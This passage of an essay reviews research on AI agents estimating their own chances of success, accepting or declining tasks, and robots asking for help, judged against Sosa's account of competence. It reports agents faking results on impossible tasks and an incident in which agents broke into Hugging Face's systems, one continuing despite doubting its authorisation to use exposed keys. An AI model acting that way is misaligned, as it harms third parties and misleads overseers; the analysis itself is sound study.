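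Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to the agents' frequent changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 changes per attempt. A low confidence estimate at step ten may concern a line of search that the agent abandons at step twelve. The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. That works for a web search, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but starting again doesn't restore files that an agent has already deleted.

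The agents in these searches may judge their results better because they can compare a candidate answer with every clue in the question, while an agent repairing a program cannot see the tests its repair has to pass.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of its chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state at each step how likely it was to finish a task. A version of the Brier score rewarded estimates close to the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

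Hathidara then asked what the model had learned. From the first step, it could identify which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### Accepting and declining work

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would turn down tasks they were likely to fail. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a short program. A correct program earned a dollar, a faulty one cost a dollar and declining cost nothing, so a model should accept if its chance of success was above 50%. The model could solve half of the tasks. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while one that judged every task correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

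Each model could see its earlier contracts and their results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from them and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of the offers, which raised its profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost nothing. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but every model continued to overestimate its chances of success. Learning was easier than it would be in ordinary work, because the instructions described a past failure as a sign of overconfidence.

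The models that earned more had become only slightly better at telling the two kinds of task apart. They had always been able to do this to some extent, but a model that accepts nearly every contract doesn't use this ability.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose more or less rationally given their estimates, and that the poor results came from the estimates. The models accepted contracts quite consistently when their estimate was above some cut-off. But Barkan and colleagues worked out the cut-offs from the models' own choices, so this consistency doesn't show that the cut-offs were right. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, which made it easy to keep the two consistent.

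Sonnet 3.5's estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate did, so its threshold for accepting must have risen. That is a sensible adjustment when the estimates are known to be too optimistic.

Agents may act on their assessments less reliably when nobody asks them for a decision. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 computer tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the 64 tasks. It also avoided faking a result, formally abandoned the task and gave the right reason in only 40.6% of the 64. These tasks test whether the agent can recognize that a job is impossible for anyone, which is easier to define than whether the job is beyond the agent's own abilities.

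Chen and colleagues connect this gap to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's investigation, one agent acknowledged that it might not be authorised to use some exposed passwords or keys, but the activity continued.

Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the agent's instructions and the program around the model, leaving the model unchanged. When they rewarded only correct abandonment, the rate rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the computer tasks used in the search. In a separate experiment with customer-service tasks, the same approach left the rate at 25% on new impossible tasks and lowered the completion rate on possible ones from 59.4% to 28.1%. Rewarding both correct abandonment and task completion avoided that drop but hardly improved abandonment on new tasks.

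An agent can choose poorly because it misjudges its chances of success or because it fails to act on a correct judgment. In the contract experiment, the models mostly followed their estimates, which were too high. In the impossible tasks, the agent often recognised the problem but failed to respond properly.

### Robots that ask for help

An agent can also ask for help instead of accepting or declining a task. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed an early method for deciding when a robot should ask. For example, if a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot has to decide whether it knows which one the person means.

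The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from a record of past cases. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect 99 example requests and record the correct action for each.
2. For each request, a language model proposes four actions. The researchers add a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives a probability to each of the five.
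3. The researchers subtract the probability of the *correct* option from 1. The resulting score is high when the model gave the right action little chance.
4. They choose a target, say 90%, and put the 99 scores in order. They take the score in place (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the lowest. Suppose it is 0.8.
5. For a new request, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
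6. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal bowl, both remain candidates and the robot asks which one the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had assigned it 0.93, the robot would have gone ahead.

The target holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th of the old scores, in which case the correct option stays in the set. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

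This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tried the method with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. The plans still met the target of 85%, but the robot needed help with 86% of the tasks, compared with 67% for a better model. A poor monitor therefore leads to more interruptions for the user rather than more mistakes.

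The guarantee mainly assumes that new requests resemble the examples, so it does not extend to a hospital if the robot's makers collected their examples in one office kitchen. It also assumes that the person who helps answers correctly, and that the robot sees the objects and carries out its plan properly. In the kitchen experiment, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

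The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose nine requests in ten are ordinary, and the method keeps the correct option for 97% of those but only 27% of the unusual ones. The average is 90%, which meets the target, but the method fails on most of the unusual requests, where the robot needs help.

*LBAP* (2024) builds on this work by combining the model's confidence with a check on whether an action is feasible. Agents that work on computers face a similar question in Chen and colleagues' impossible tasks, where the right response may be to stop altogether.

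### Whether AI monitoring is a second-order competence

An agent that predicts its failures and acts on those predictions does some of what Diana does when she chooses her shots. To have a second-order competence, it should assess its chances reliably as circumstances change. The assessment should also be the agent's own and guide its actions.

The evidence is weakest on reliability. Most of the models rank tasks better than chance, but Sosa also requires the agent to recognise that it is *likely enough* to succeed. A model that predicts a 77% success rate and achieves 22% is usually wrong about that. A competence need only work in suitable conditions, so the agents in Li and colleagues' experiment may be competent at judging the answers they find at the end of a search. But we cannot infer that the same agents could judge a repair to a program.

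It is less obvious when an assessment counts as the agent's own. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only fixed features of software tasks, before any agent had started work. The predictor reached an AUC of 0.841, far better than the models in Kaddour and colleagues' study did on that study's harder tasks. An agent could therefore predict its results fairly well by knowing which tasks are hard, without knowing anything about itself.

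Knowledge of tasks can still be part of self-knowledge. An archer judges her chances largely by the distance to the target, but she would lower her estimate if she had hurt her shoulder. Researchers could test an agent similarly by removing one of its tools, or replacing its model with a weaker one, and asking it again how likely it is to succeed at the same tasks. If its success rate fell but its estimates stayed the same, it would be estimating the difficulty of the tasks rather than its own chances.

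The evidence for guidance is better, at least when a model has to choose explicitly. The contract decisions followed the stated estimates, and Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's activations and so changed how often it abstained. Chen and colleagues' results show that the link between estimates and decisions can fail during longer tasks.

In a harder case, a company trains a small, separate program that reliably predicts when its model will be wrong and blocks those answers before the user sees them. But the model itself has not assessed anything, and it would produce the same answers if someone removed the program.

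In one test by Chen and colleagues, the program around the agent wrote the notices that abandoned tasks. Counting notices alone would have given the agent credit for 53 of the 64 tasks. Chen and colleagues gave it none, because it had written none of the notices itself. This rule is right for measuring what the agent can do. A user of the whole product may not care which part wrote the notice, since she gets the same protection from bad answers either way.

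The veto could belong to the combined system even though it does not belong to the model. People also have parts that check other parts, and Diana still gets credit for holding back even if one region of her brain restrained another. Whether the combined system deserves similar credit depends on how closely its parts work together. If the company installs a better model and the program keeps blocking the same questions as before, it is only applying a record of the old model's mistakes. If the program keeps learning from the new model's results and adjusts its vetoes, it is more reasonable to say that the system monitors itself. The engineers would still deserve credit for building it, as a teacher does for a pupil's skill.

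A good judge outside the model may also fail to help it. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) describes controllers that decide whether an agent should continue, investigate, recover or give up, and reports that they raised the agent's costs without making it succeed more often. A veto is simpler than such a controller because it only has to block an answer, not get the agent back on course.

Sosa's definitions give little support to the objection that a machine cannot have a first-order competence. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and he allows that perception can have an aim because of its function, without any intention. An agent trained to repair software also has a function, and some of its repairs succeed because of what it learned. Sosa also allows second-order awareness to be subconscious, so a lack of conscious thought would not rule out a second-order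 competence. On Henderson and Horgan's view, the agent would not even need a belief about itself.

The objection is stronger when it concerns judgment. In Sosa's sense, to judge is to affirm something in order to get it right through competence, and a language model may have no such aim. It learned from text in which people express confidence, so the "73%" it writes may be what a programmer would typically say about a neat-looking repair. Unlike the oncologist, who has to answer to her patient, the model also has nothing at stake if it is wrong.

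If the models were only imitating, we would expect their estimates not to depend on their own results. GPT-4.1 fits this description fairly well, since repeated failures hardly affected what it predicted or accepted. Sonnet 3.5 fits it less well, because it changed its choices after failing. But a model could have learned from text that people become more careful after losing money, and be imitating that too. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether language models have metacognition or only mimic it, and the studies they survey include evidence for both.

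Imitating self-assessment would be good enough for deciding whether to rely on an agent if the agent's estimates tracked its real chances of success under new conditions. A company can test this by changing the agent's tools and tasks and comparing its estimates with its results. Imitation would not be enough for reflective knowledge in Sosa's sense, which requires the agent to understand its own assessment as a reason to go ahead, and it is much less clear how to test for that understanding.
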